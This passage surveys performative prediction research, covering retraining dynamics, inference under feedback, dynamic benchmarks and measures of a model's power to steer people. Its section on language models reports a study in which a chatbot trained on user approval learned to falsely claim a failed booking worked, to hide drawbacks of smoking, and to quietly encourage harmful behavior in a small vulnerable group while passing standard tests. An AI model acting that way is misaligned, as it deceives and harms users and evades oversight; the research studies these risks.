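Batches that grow quickly seem to work best, but no schedule of batch sizes can do much better than repeated risk minimization with unlimited data. If each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by 0.9, reducing that distance from 1 to 0.01 takes 44 deployments, however large the batches are.

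The better method also depends on the strength of the response. For greedy deployment, the curvature that pulls the model toward the stable point is effectively γ − εβ, which is close to zero when ε is near the limit. Under lazy deployment, the population stays fixed between deployments, so a strong response interferes less with learning. In an experiment on estimating an average that rose with the published estimate, greedy deployment did better under weak responses and lazy deployment did better under strong ones. In the credit simulation, greedy deployment was better at ε = 0.001 and lazy deployment was much better at ε = 100.

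Collecting more data is often easier than deploying a new model. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues mention the engineering work that each release requires and the burden on people of adapting to each new model. Greedy deployment also makes testing harder, because each model is in use for a single data point and so has no holdout set of its own.

### Retraining on all past data

The results so far require a limit on how strongly the population responds to the model. Farina and Perdomo removed that requirement in 2026. In their method, the evaluator retrains on all the data collected so far instead of only the latest batch, and the final product is a random mixture of the models deployed along the way.

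With the all-or-nothing drivers, who switch roads at a forecast of 50%, forecasts retrained on the latest outcome never settle. Suppose the forecaster instead starts with a forecast of 0 and then publishes the average of all past outcomes. The forecasts are 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43 and so on. They settle near 0.5 because each new outcome has less effect on the average than the one before.

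The general result is about no-regret algorithms, which repeatedly choose a model, see a data point and update. An algorithm's regret is the total loss of the models it chose minus the total loss of the single model that would have done best on the same data. A no-regret algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T.

Farina and Perdomo proved that if a no-regret algorithm deploys T models and draws one data point from each model's population, the mixture that gives each model equal weight is stable to within Regret/T. The statement holds on average over the data, for any bounded loss and any distribution map. Its proof has two parts:

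1. The algorithm chooses each model before drawing that model's data point. The model's loss on the point is therefore, on average, equal to its performative risk. The same is true when any fixed rival is scored on the same points, so luck in the draws cancels out on average.
2. What remains is the gap between the losses of the deployed models and those of the best fixed rival on the observed data. This is the regret divided by T.

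No assumption about the population is necessary because the standard regret guarantees already hold against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data. A population that responds to a model can't cause more regret than such an opponent could.

Retraining on all past data is an online algorithm called follow-the-leader. If the loss is γ-strongly convex and its slope never exceeds S, the mixture after T rounds is stable to within S²(ln T + 1)/(2γT). For the drivers, S and γ are both 2, so the bound is (ln T + 1)/T, or about 0.008 after 1,000 rounds. Retraining on only the latest outcome isn't a no-regret algorithm, because it has a loss of 1 in every round, while a constant forecast of 0.5 would have had a loss of 0.25.

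For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, online gradient descent gives a mixture that is stable to within a constant times 1/√T. In the linear-loss example, its steps shrink over time instead of jumping to the best model for the latest data. With the paper's step sizes, it moves from θ = 0.1 to −0.1, 0.041, −0.006 and then exactly 0, the stable model that full retraining did not reach.

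A practical drawback of the guarantee is that the evaluator has to deploy a new model for every data point and then assign people to models at random, including some poor early ones. The mixture, like a single stable model, may also have high performative risk. But the result explains why retraining on all the accumulated data tends to weaken a feedback loop that would continue if the model were retrained on only the latest batch.

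The first part of the proof also lets the evaluator test the mixture without a separate holdout. If the evaluator records each model's loss on its own data point before using that point for training, the average of these losses estimates the mixture's performative risk. With 10,000 rounds and losses between 0 and 1, a version of Hoeffding's inequality for sequential data gives a margin of error of 0.0136 at 95% confidence, the same as for a holdout of 10,000 independent draws.

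### Errors that carry over

Sampling error also makes it harder for an evaluator to tell where retraining is heading. Suppose that in the first round with the coin, chance makes the refitted model 0.21 instead of 0.20. Deploying 0.21 makes the coin slightly more one-sided than deploying 0.20 would, so without new sampling error the next refit would give 0.242 instead of 0.24. A fifth of the first error carries over into the second round, where new sampling error adds to it.

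In the first of two papers titled *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) proved a central limit theorem for a fixed number of retraining rounds. By this theorem, with large samples, the gap between the retrained model and the one that unlimited data would give is approximately normally distributed. In the second, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) simplified the formula for the gap's variance and extended the theory to gradient descent.

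For a model with one parameter, let g be the slope of retraining, which is the change in the refitted model per unit change in the deployed one. It is 0.2 for the coin and 0.5 for the bank. If sampling alone gives each refit a variance of v, and Vₜ is the total variance after t rounds, then

Vₜ₊₁ = g²Vₜ + v

After many rounds, the total variance approaches v(1 + g² + g⁴ + …) = v/(1 − g²). An evaluator who treats the latest refit as an ordinary estimate uses v and so reports an interval that is too narrow.

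| Slope g | Long-run variance, as a multiple of v | Actual coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.04 | 94.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 91% |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 61% |
| 0.99 | 50 | 22% |

Only the square of g matters, so self-negating forecasts cause the same problem as self-fulfilling ones. A larger sample in each round reduces the inherited error, but further rounds of retraining don't remove it.

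This problem affects statements about the model's parameters, such as the credit-score cutoff a bank's policy would settle on, but not the usual margin of error for the deployed model's risk on a fresh holdout.

To correct the interval, the evaluator has to estimate g, which can't be done with data from only one deployment. Both papers use small experiments called policy perturbations. While the main model is in use, the evaluator also deploys copies with one parameter changed slightly, and collects data from each. Li and colleagues suggest that a company could do this by setting slightly different prices in different local markets. The evaluator then uses a technique called score matching to fit a model of how the probability of each data point changes with the parameters, and calculates g from that model. Choosing the size of the changes involves the same trade-off as in Izzo and colleagues'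 method of comparing deployments.

Li and colleagues tested their intervals in 1,000 simulated trials of a regression with two parameters. Coverage approached 90% as the number of labeled data points grew. They could also narrow the intervals by adding machine-made labels for unlabeled records, weighted by how useful those labels were. However, the population responded very weakly in this simulation, with ε of about 0.02. Hardly any error could pass from one round to the next, so the trials barely tested the correction for inherited error.

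Gao and colleagues tested it more thoroughly, with 10,000 repetitions in each of four settings. Two were simulated loan markets in which high interest rates drive away low-risk borrowers, leaving riskier applicants. The third used data from a study of a program that encourages students to see ability as something they can develop. In the simulation, students with a low predicted chance of success were more likely to receive the program, and a neural network fitted to the data determined the program's effect on their results.

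The fourth setting was a language model that trains its own router. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered math word problems and commonsense questions in either a fast or a slow mode. The router chose a mode at random for each of five attempts at a question, with probabilities that depended on the question. Each attempt was scored by correctness minus a small penalty for length, and the mode of the best attempt won. The router then learned to predict the winning mode. This creates feedback because a mode that gets more attempts has more chances to win.

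The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the stable model. The first method fits the model only once. The other two retrain it and widen their intervals to allow for the remaining distance to the stable model, which tends to push their coverage above 95%.

| Setting | Typical slope | One fit only | Retraining, latest sampling error only | Retraining, inherited error included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
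| Loan market, weak response | 0.008 | 81.98% | 95.23% | 95.24% |
| Loan market, strong response | 0.57 | 4.43% | 92.11% | 96.60% |
| Students | 0.13 | 80.35% | 96.42% | 96.58% |
| Language-model router | 0.07 | 84.86% | 98.60% | 98.61% |

Retraining made a large difference in every setting. The single fit's intervals were accurate for the best model for the initial population, but that wasn't the stable model. Correcting for the inherited error mattered only when the response was strong. In that setting, intervals for the model that unlimited data would have given after the same 20 rounds covered it 88.77% of the time without the correction and 94.67% with it. The one-parameter formula predicts about 89% without the correction for a slope of 0.57, which agrees well with the simulation.

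The router can choose poorly even when its interval is accurate. On the math problems, the slow mode had an average score of 0.71 and the fast mode 0.11. Yet the stable router chose the slow mode only 56% of the time, for an average score of 0.45. Choosing it 90% of the time, the maximum the design allowed, would have given about 0.65. The router was stable for its training loss, which rewards predicting winners rather than choosing the better mode.

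### Test sets made from models' mistakes

Evaluators who run a dynamic benchmark deliberately create a feedback loop by adding the current model's mistakes to the next round's data. *Dynabench* (2021) describes Adversarial NLI, a dataset for testing whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. Its creators collected it over several rounds against opposing models, hoping to make a changing test that models would not quickly master. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored barely above chance on it.

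Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, asked how far dynamic benchmarking can reduce a model's error on a fixed population D. In their basic design, model builders can always find a classifier with an error rate of at most e on the current data. Annotators then find the part of D it gets wrong, and the next round's data are an equal mixture of the original data and all the error sets found so far. The final classifier is a majority vote of the models from every round.

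If e were zero, three rounds would be enough for a perfect classifier. Each new model would be right on all the earlier models' mistakes, so no two models would be wrong on the same example, and at least two of the three votes would always be correct.

With a small positive e, the majority vote after three rounds has an error of order e². Suppose the original data come from D itself:

- The first model is wrong on at most a share e of D. Its mistakes make up half of the second round's data, so the second model is wrong on at most 2e of those mistakes. The two models share mistakes on at most 2e² of D.
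- The second model's error on D is at most 2e, because the original data make up the other half of its mixture.
- The third model's data have three equal parts, so it is wrong on at most 3e of each earlier model's mistakes. It shares mistakes with the first model on at most 3e² of D, and with the second on at most 6e².

The majority vote is wrong only where at least two models are wrong, which is at most 11e² of D. If e is 1%, this bound is about 0.1%.

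More rounds may not help. Shirali and colleagues proved that for any number of rounds and any way of weighting the error sets, there are cases in which the error stays at order e². This happens because a new model can lose accuracy on older data. After 19 rounds of collection, the equal mixture has 20 parts, each with a weight of 5%. If e is 5%, the next model can meet its 5% error target and still be wrong on every example in one old part. In simulations on two popular datasets, progress also stalled after a few rounds.

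Wrong labels make the problem worse. Even a model that classifies everything correctly will be marked wrong on every mislabeled example, and annotators who search for its errors will find only those examples. Over time the benchmark fills with labeling mistakes and represents the original population less and less.

A more complex design can reduce the error further. The organizers run several dynamic benchmarks, combine the resulting models, and start another round of data collection from the combined model. With two such levels, the error falls to order e³, but coordinating model builders and annotators takes much more work.

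In either design, the test set changes between rounds, so models' scores from different rounds aren't comparable. But the annotators' work doesn't change D, so an evaluator can measure progress throughout on a random sample set aside from D at the start and kept out of every round. A reusable holdout can protect this sample from the effects of repeated testing.

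## When a model lowers its loss by changing people

A deployed model can have a low loss because it predicts the population well as it is, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or because it moves the population to where the loss is lower, which they call steering. A video service, for example, can learn what each viewer likes, or it can keep showing one kind of video until viewers click on little else. Even an exact figure for performative risk, the loss after deployment, doesn't distinguish learning from steering, because it is the sum of the risk on the old population and the deployment shift.

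### A lower loss from worse outcomes

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case from cancer care. A hospital has given radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer, and now wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumor growth rate, and treats only patients with a good forecast, those with slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who would benefit most.

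Suppose half of the patients have slow tumors and a 60% chance of survival with or without treatment. The other half have fast tumors, with a 40% chance if treated and 20% if not. The model's forecasts of 60% and 40% have an average squared loss of 0.24 on the old records. After deployment, survival in the fast-tumor group falls to 20%, and these extra deaths improve the model's scores. The loss falls to 0.22, although the forecast for that group is now wrong, and refitting lowers it to 0.20. The AUC, which is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random nonsurvivor (a tie counts as half), rises from 0.60 to 0.71.

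A calibration check, which compares forecast rates with observed ones, would detect the change in survival in the second group, but it would also flag a model that had saved lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment hasn't changed the outcomes and is therefore useless for treatment decisions.

### What minimizing performative risk does to people

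The hospital lowered its loss by accident, whereas a developer who minimizes performative risk searches for such reductions. Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, worked out the effect of this search on a population with a yes-or-no outcome. If the forecast is f and the outcome then happens with probability q, the average squared loss has the same two parts as for the coin, the forecast's error and the outcome's own uncertainty:

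PR = (f − q)² + q(1 − q)

When q depends on f, it can therefore pay to accept some error in exchange for a more predictable outcome.

One of their examples is a company that forecasts how often its drug works. A placebo effect makes the forecast partly self-fulfilling. Suppose the cure rate after publication is 0.7 times the original rate plus 0.3 times the forecast. The table compares an honest forecast with the one that minimizes performative risk, for a good drug and a poor one.

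| Original cure rate | Forecast | Cure rate after publication | Forecast error | Uncertainty | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% (honest) | 70% | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 70% | 85% (optimal) | 74.5% | 0.011 | 0.190 | 0.201 |
| 30% | 30% (honest) | 30% | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 30% | 15% (optimal) | 25.5% | 0.011 | 0.190 | 0.201 |

The optimal forecast is exaggerated in both cases, and the loss falls by the same 0.009. In every hundred patients, 4.5 more recover with the good drug and 4.5 fewer with the poor one. Even when more patients recover, exaggerated figures make it harder to find the best drug on the market. The exaggeration also grows quickly, and at an original cure rate of 79% or more, the optimal forecast is 100%.

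Minimizing performative risk can move people less than ordinary forecasting does. Suppose road A would be the less busy of two roads 70% of the time, and drivers act against the forecast with the same strength of 0.3. A forecaster who ignores the response publishes 70%, and the true figure drops to 58%. A forecaster who minimizes performative risk publishes about 59%, and the true figure drops only to 61%. The second forecaster disturbs traffic less and has a lower loss (0.238 instead of 0.258). Tsoy and colleagues also show that when forecasts are self-negating, no forecast can both be accurate and leave the outcome unchanged. In this example, the forecaster would have to publish 30% to keep the true figure at 70%.

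These results assume a linear response. Tsoy and colleagues argue that the results should hold at least roughly for other weak responses, since any smooth response is close to linear over a small range.

### Measuring the power to steer

A firm can gain by steering only if its decisions can move people. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner proposed a measure of this ability in *Performative Power* (2022). An investigator lists actions the firm could take, such as changes to a ranking algorithm, and chooses a distance between data points. The firm's performative power is then

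P = the maximum over actions f of the average over users u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

where z(u) is the user's data under current practice, z_f(u) is what the data would be under action f, and E averages over chance. If the outcome is whether a user clicks on a certain link, and the most influential action would change this for 10% of users, P is 0.1.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use performative power, P, to bound how much a firm can lower its loss by steering the population. When the actions include every model the firm could deploy, the best model for the current population has a performative risk at most ξP above the lowest possible, where ξ depends on how sharply the loss changes with the data. A firm with no performative power can therefore lower its loss only by learning to predict the current population better. In a simple economic model, a monopoly has the most power, and two firms with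 interchangeable services have none.

Measuring the effect of any one action gives a lower limit on P. *Performative Power* uses an existing study of search advertising, in which moving an ad from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per viewing. This increase is small in absolute terms, but it is 21% of the second slot's click rate.

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) reports an experiment on search results. It was prompted by a European antitrust case in which Google's parent company was fined €2.42 billion for favoring its own shopping service. The researchers had no access to Google's algorithm, so they built a browser extension that rearranged the results page before the user saw it. For each search, the extension randomly left the page alone, swapped two results, or hid ads and shopping boxes. This took about 40 milliseconds, too short for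 people to notice. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 volunteers used the extension, and the analysis covers 45,625 clicks, almost all on Google.

| Change to the page | Share of its clicks that the top result loses |
|---|---|
| Top result moves down one place | 44% |
| Top result moves down two places | 63% |
| Shopping box appears* | 23% |
| Ads and shopping box appear* | 44% |
| Down one place, and shopping box appears* | 53% |
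| Down one place, and ads and shopping box appear* | 66% |

*Only for the 3.2% of events in which Google showed a shopping box.

The top result got 43% of clicks in its normal position and 24% when it appeared one place lower. The volunteers were people the researchers knew or contacted, not a random sample of the public, but the European Commission had reported an effect of similar size in Britain for a drop of two places.

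In the experiment, whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. A model that forecasts the most clicks for its own top result would therefore look right under any of these rankings, and each ranking is close to performatively stable. The loss alone doesn't show how much of that success comes from relevance rather than position. The experiment shows that relevance does matter, since Google's first choice got more clicks in first place than other results did when they were put there.

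The researchers also outline how a competition authority might use these figures. If Google supplies 80% of a shopping site's referrals, and 70% of those come while the site is in the top two results, Google could divert about 30% of the site's referrals. They call this estimate conservative, but it uses the 66% in the last row of the table. Using the 44% for a one-place drop gives about 20%. Both are estimates of what Google could do, so an authority would need other evidence to show that Google had done it or that shoppers were worse off.

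### When training rewards influence

A forecaster scored over several rounds has another reason to influence outcomes. Suppose the drug company updates its forecasts so quickly that each outcome is settled before patients react to the latest forecast. The best forecast for the 70% drug is 70% if only one round counts. Adding a second round with a weight of 0.9 raises the best first forecast to 76%, because the higher forecast makes the second outcome easier to predict.

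A developer might hope to avoid this by training a model to care only about the present. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether that works. They call an incentive hidden if a learner could raise its score by influencing its own future inputs, but its training doesn't lead it to do so. In one test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action:

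| Previous action | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always raises the immediate reward by 0.5 and lowers the next round's reward by 1. A learner that maximizes only its immediate reward should therefore defect.

Simple learners did defect almost every time. But many populations ended up cooperating under population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. This was especially true of large populations with frequent selection. Each learner still trained only on its immediate reward, but those that happened to cooperate tended to have higher rewards at selection time, so their behavior spread. In a second test, learners trained the same way made a worse forecast of one quantity because this made another quantity easier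 to predict later.

Cooperation can also arise without selection between learners. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs without it. Q-learning usually repeats its last action, so it mostly receives a reward of 0 for cooperating and −0.5 for defecting, and it can attribute the effect of its previous action to the current one.

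Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choices changed readers' interests and determined which readers came back. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but the readership also changed faster and readers' interests changed more. At equal accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that weaker models couldn't exploit their influence. The researchers built this influence into the simulation, so the results are evidence about training methods, not about how real readers behave.

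This matters to evaluators because they often choose which model to keep. Suppose a company runs several recommenders for a month and keeps the one with the best final accuracy. That choice favors recommenders that made their audience more predictable, even if the company trained all of them only on immediate clicks.

### Environments that respond to a policy

In reinforcement learning, a policy chooses an action in each state and collects rewards over time. Its actions can move people from one state to another, but the standard theory assumes that the rules behind those movements and rewards stay fixed. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) let these rules depend on the policy. For example, pedestrians may behave differently once self-driving cars are on the road. The definitions of stable and optimal models also apply to policies, with the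 highest reward replacing the lowest risk.

Their smallest example has one state and two actions. If the policy chooses action a with probability θ, a earns 0.5 − εθ and b earns 0.5 + εθ. With ε = 0.2, always choosing b is stable and earns 0.5 per step. The optimal policy chooses a with probability 0.25, although a then earns 0.45 and b earns 0.55, for an average of 0.525. Retraining on these rewards would drop a, and the reward for b would then fall back to 0.5.

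Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable policy if the learner's objective includes a large enough penalty and the environment responds smoothly. The penalty their theorem requires grows with the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ), where γ here is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step ahead relative to an immediate one. That fourth power is 10,000 for γ = 0.9 and 100 million for γ = 0.99, so the guarantee is hardest to use for policies that plan far ahead. Later papers on stable and optimal policies include *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

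Each round of retraining treats the current rules as fixed, so any change in them is a side effect, whereas a search for the optimal policy rewards a policy for changing them. One way to tell these apart is to ask whether the developer's procedure would have picked the same policy if the policy had no influence on the population. By this test, the hospital's model changed its population as a side effect, while population-based training rewarded the change. Ordinary reinforcement learning can reward changing people even when the rules are fixed. If a recommender's states include viewers' interests, training rewards it for moving viewers toward interests that bring more clicks.

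A model that changes people as a side effect can do as much damage as one that is rewarded for steering them. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2024) simulates people who decide whether to contribute to a common goal after seeing forecasts of what others will do. Retraining for accuracy often led to the outcome with the lowest welfare, although nothing in the procedure rewarded low welfare.

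### Language models that train on users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies rewarded influence in chatbots. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained language model, on ratings from simulated users, and harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip and got an error that the user couldn't see. It learned to claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of going. In another, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings, so the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.

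The smoking case is steering in the strict sense, because the chatbot changed what users did and training rewarded the change. The researchers call that setup unrealistic. A third experiment is closer to learning. Some users wanted encouragement for harmful behavior and rated the chatbot highly for giving it. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the chatbot learned to recognize them from background details and encouraged them, while giving everyone else proper advice. Showing that a model is learning rather than steering therefore doesn't show that it is harmless.

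An evaluator can easily miss harm to so few people. A random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none of these users. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little or no increase after training. Since the users were simulated, the study shows that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how common manipulation is in chatbots that people use.

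### Safeguards and their costs

One safeguard is to score models on a population they can't influence, such as an old holdout set. A model then can't improve its score by steering people, but the score no longer measures the loss that will occur after deployment. The model may also still change people's behavior. In the traffic example, the forecaster who ignored drivers' response to the forecast moved them further than the one who minimized performative risk.

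Krueger and colleagues tried a training version of this, called context swapping, which rotates learners through parallel copies of the environment. When a learner changes one copy, the next learner there gets the benefit. This largely removed the unwanted behavior in their two tests, although some small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It didn't work well in the simulated recommender. It also requires copies that don't affect one another, which a company with one set of users may not have.

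Williams and colleagues tried mixing safety data into the training of language models. The models did better on safety tests, but their harmful behavior hardly decreased. Using another language model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

An evaluator can also limit how far a model may move the population. Suppose a regulator allows the drug company's forecast to change the cure rate by at most two percentage points. The best permitted forecast for the good drug is then about 77% instead of 85%. This changes the cure rate less than half as much, but the company still gets 69% of the reduction in loss, so most of the incentive remains. The limit also treats a two-point rise in the cure rate the same as a two-point fall. If the limit applies only to the average, it still allows large changes to a small group, such as the 2%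 of users in the chatbot experiment.

The third option is to measure people's welfare separately from the loss. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend judging medical models by their effect on treatment decisions and patient outcomes. In the cancer example, average survival falls from 50% to 40%. A randomized trial with about 390 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. The trial would take time and money, and would expose some patients to a harmful policy. An organization that acts on the welfare figures may also have to accept less accurate forecasts. In the simulation of contributions to a common goal, using forecasts to encourage cooperation raised welfare but made the forecasts less accurate.

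Welfare measures can also reveal harm to people who are classified correctly. When the bank raised its cutoff from 600 to 620 because applicants could gain 20 points, its error rate stayed the same. But creditworthy applicants with scores from 600 to 619 now had to improve their records to get a loan they would have received before. Researchers call this social burden. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that the optimal rule under the standard assumption, that applicants are perfectly rational, imposes the highest social burden of the optimal rules under a broad class of assumptions about behavior.

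### When steering is the purpose

Many organizations make predictions because they want to change the outcome, like the school districts that try to prevent the dropouts they predict. Lee and Zrnic mention disease forecasts that guide efforts to slow an outbreak, and Krueger and colleagues give the example of a collision alert that helps drivers avoid the crash it predicts. The job training that *Performative Learning Theory* considers has a similar aim. De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, make the objection most directly. They discuss systems that score police officers' risk of involvement in an adverse event, such as misconduct, so that supervisors can intervene early. The designers want behavior to change, so an evaluator shouldn't treat that change as a distortion to remove.

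Performative risk can rank a harmful system above a helpful one. Suppose a school's model gives each student in a group an 80% chance of dropping out. If the forecast changes nothing, 80% drop out and the average squared loss is 0.16. If the school helps the students and only 40% drop out, the loss rises to 0.40. If the forecast discourages them and 95% drop out, the loss falls to 0.07.

*How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (2021) adds that steering to lower the loss can sometimes benefit both the developer and the people concerned, and recommends studying the population that the optimal model produces. This objection is a good reason not to forbid or limit all movement, but it makes it more important to measure outcomes separately from the loss. De Unánue and Sobrino propose comparing a system's effects with those of the organization's current practice. They add that which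 effects are desirable is a political choice for the people with a stake in the system, not its engineers. The school would then compare dropout rates with and without the warnings, since a change in the model's loss could mean either that more students graduated or that more gave up.
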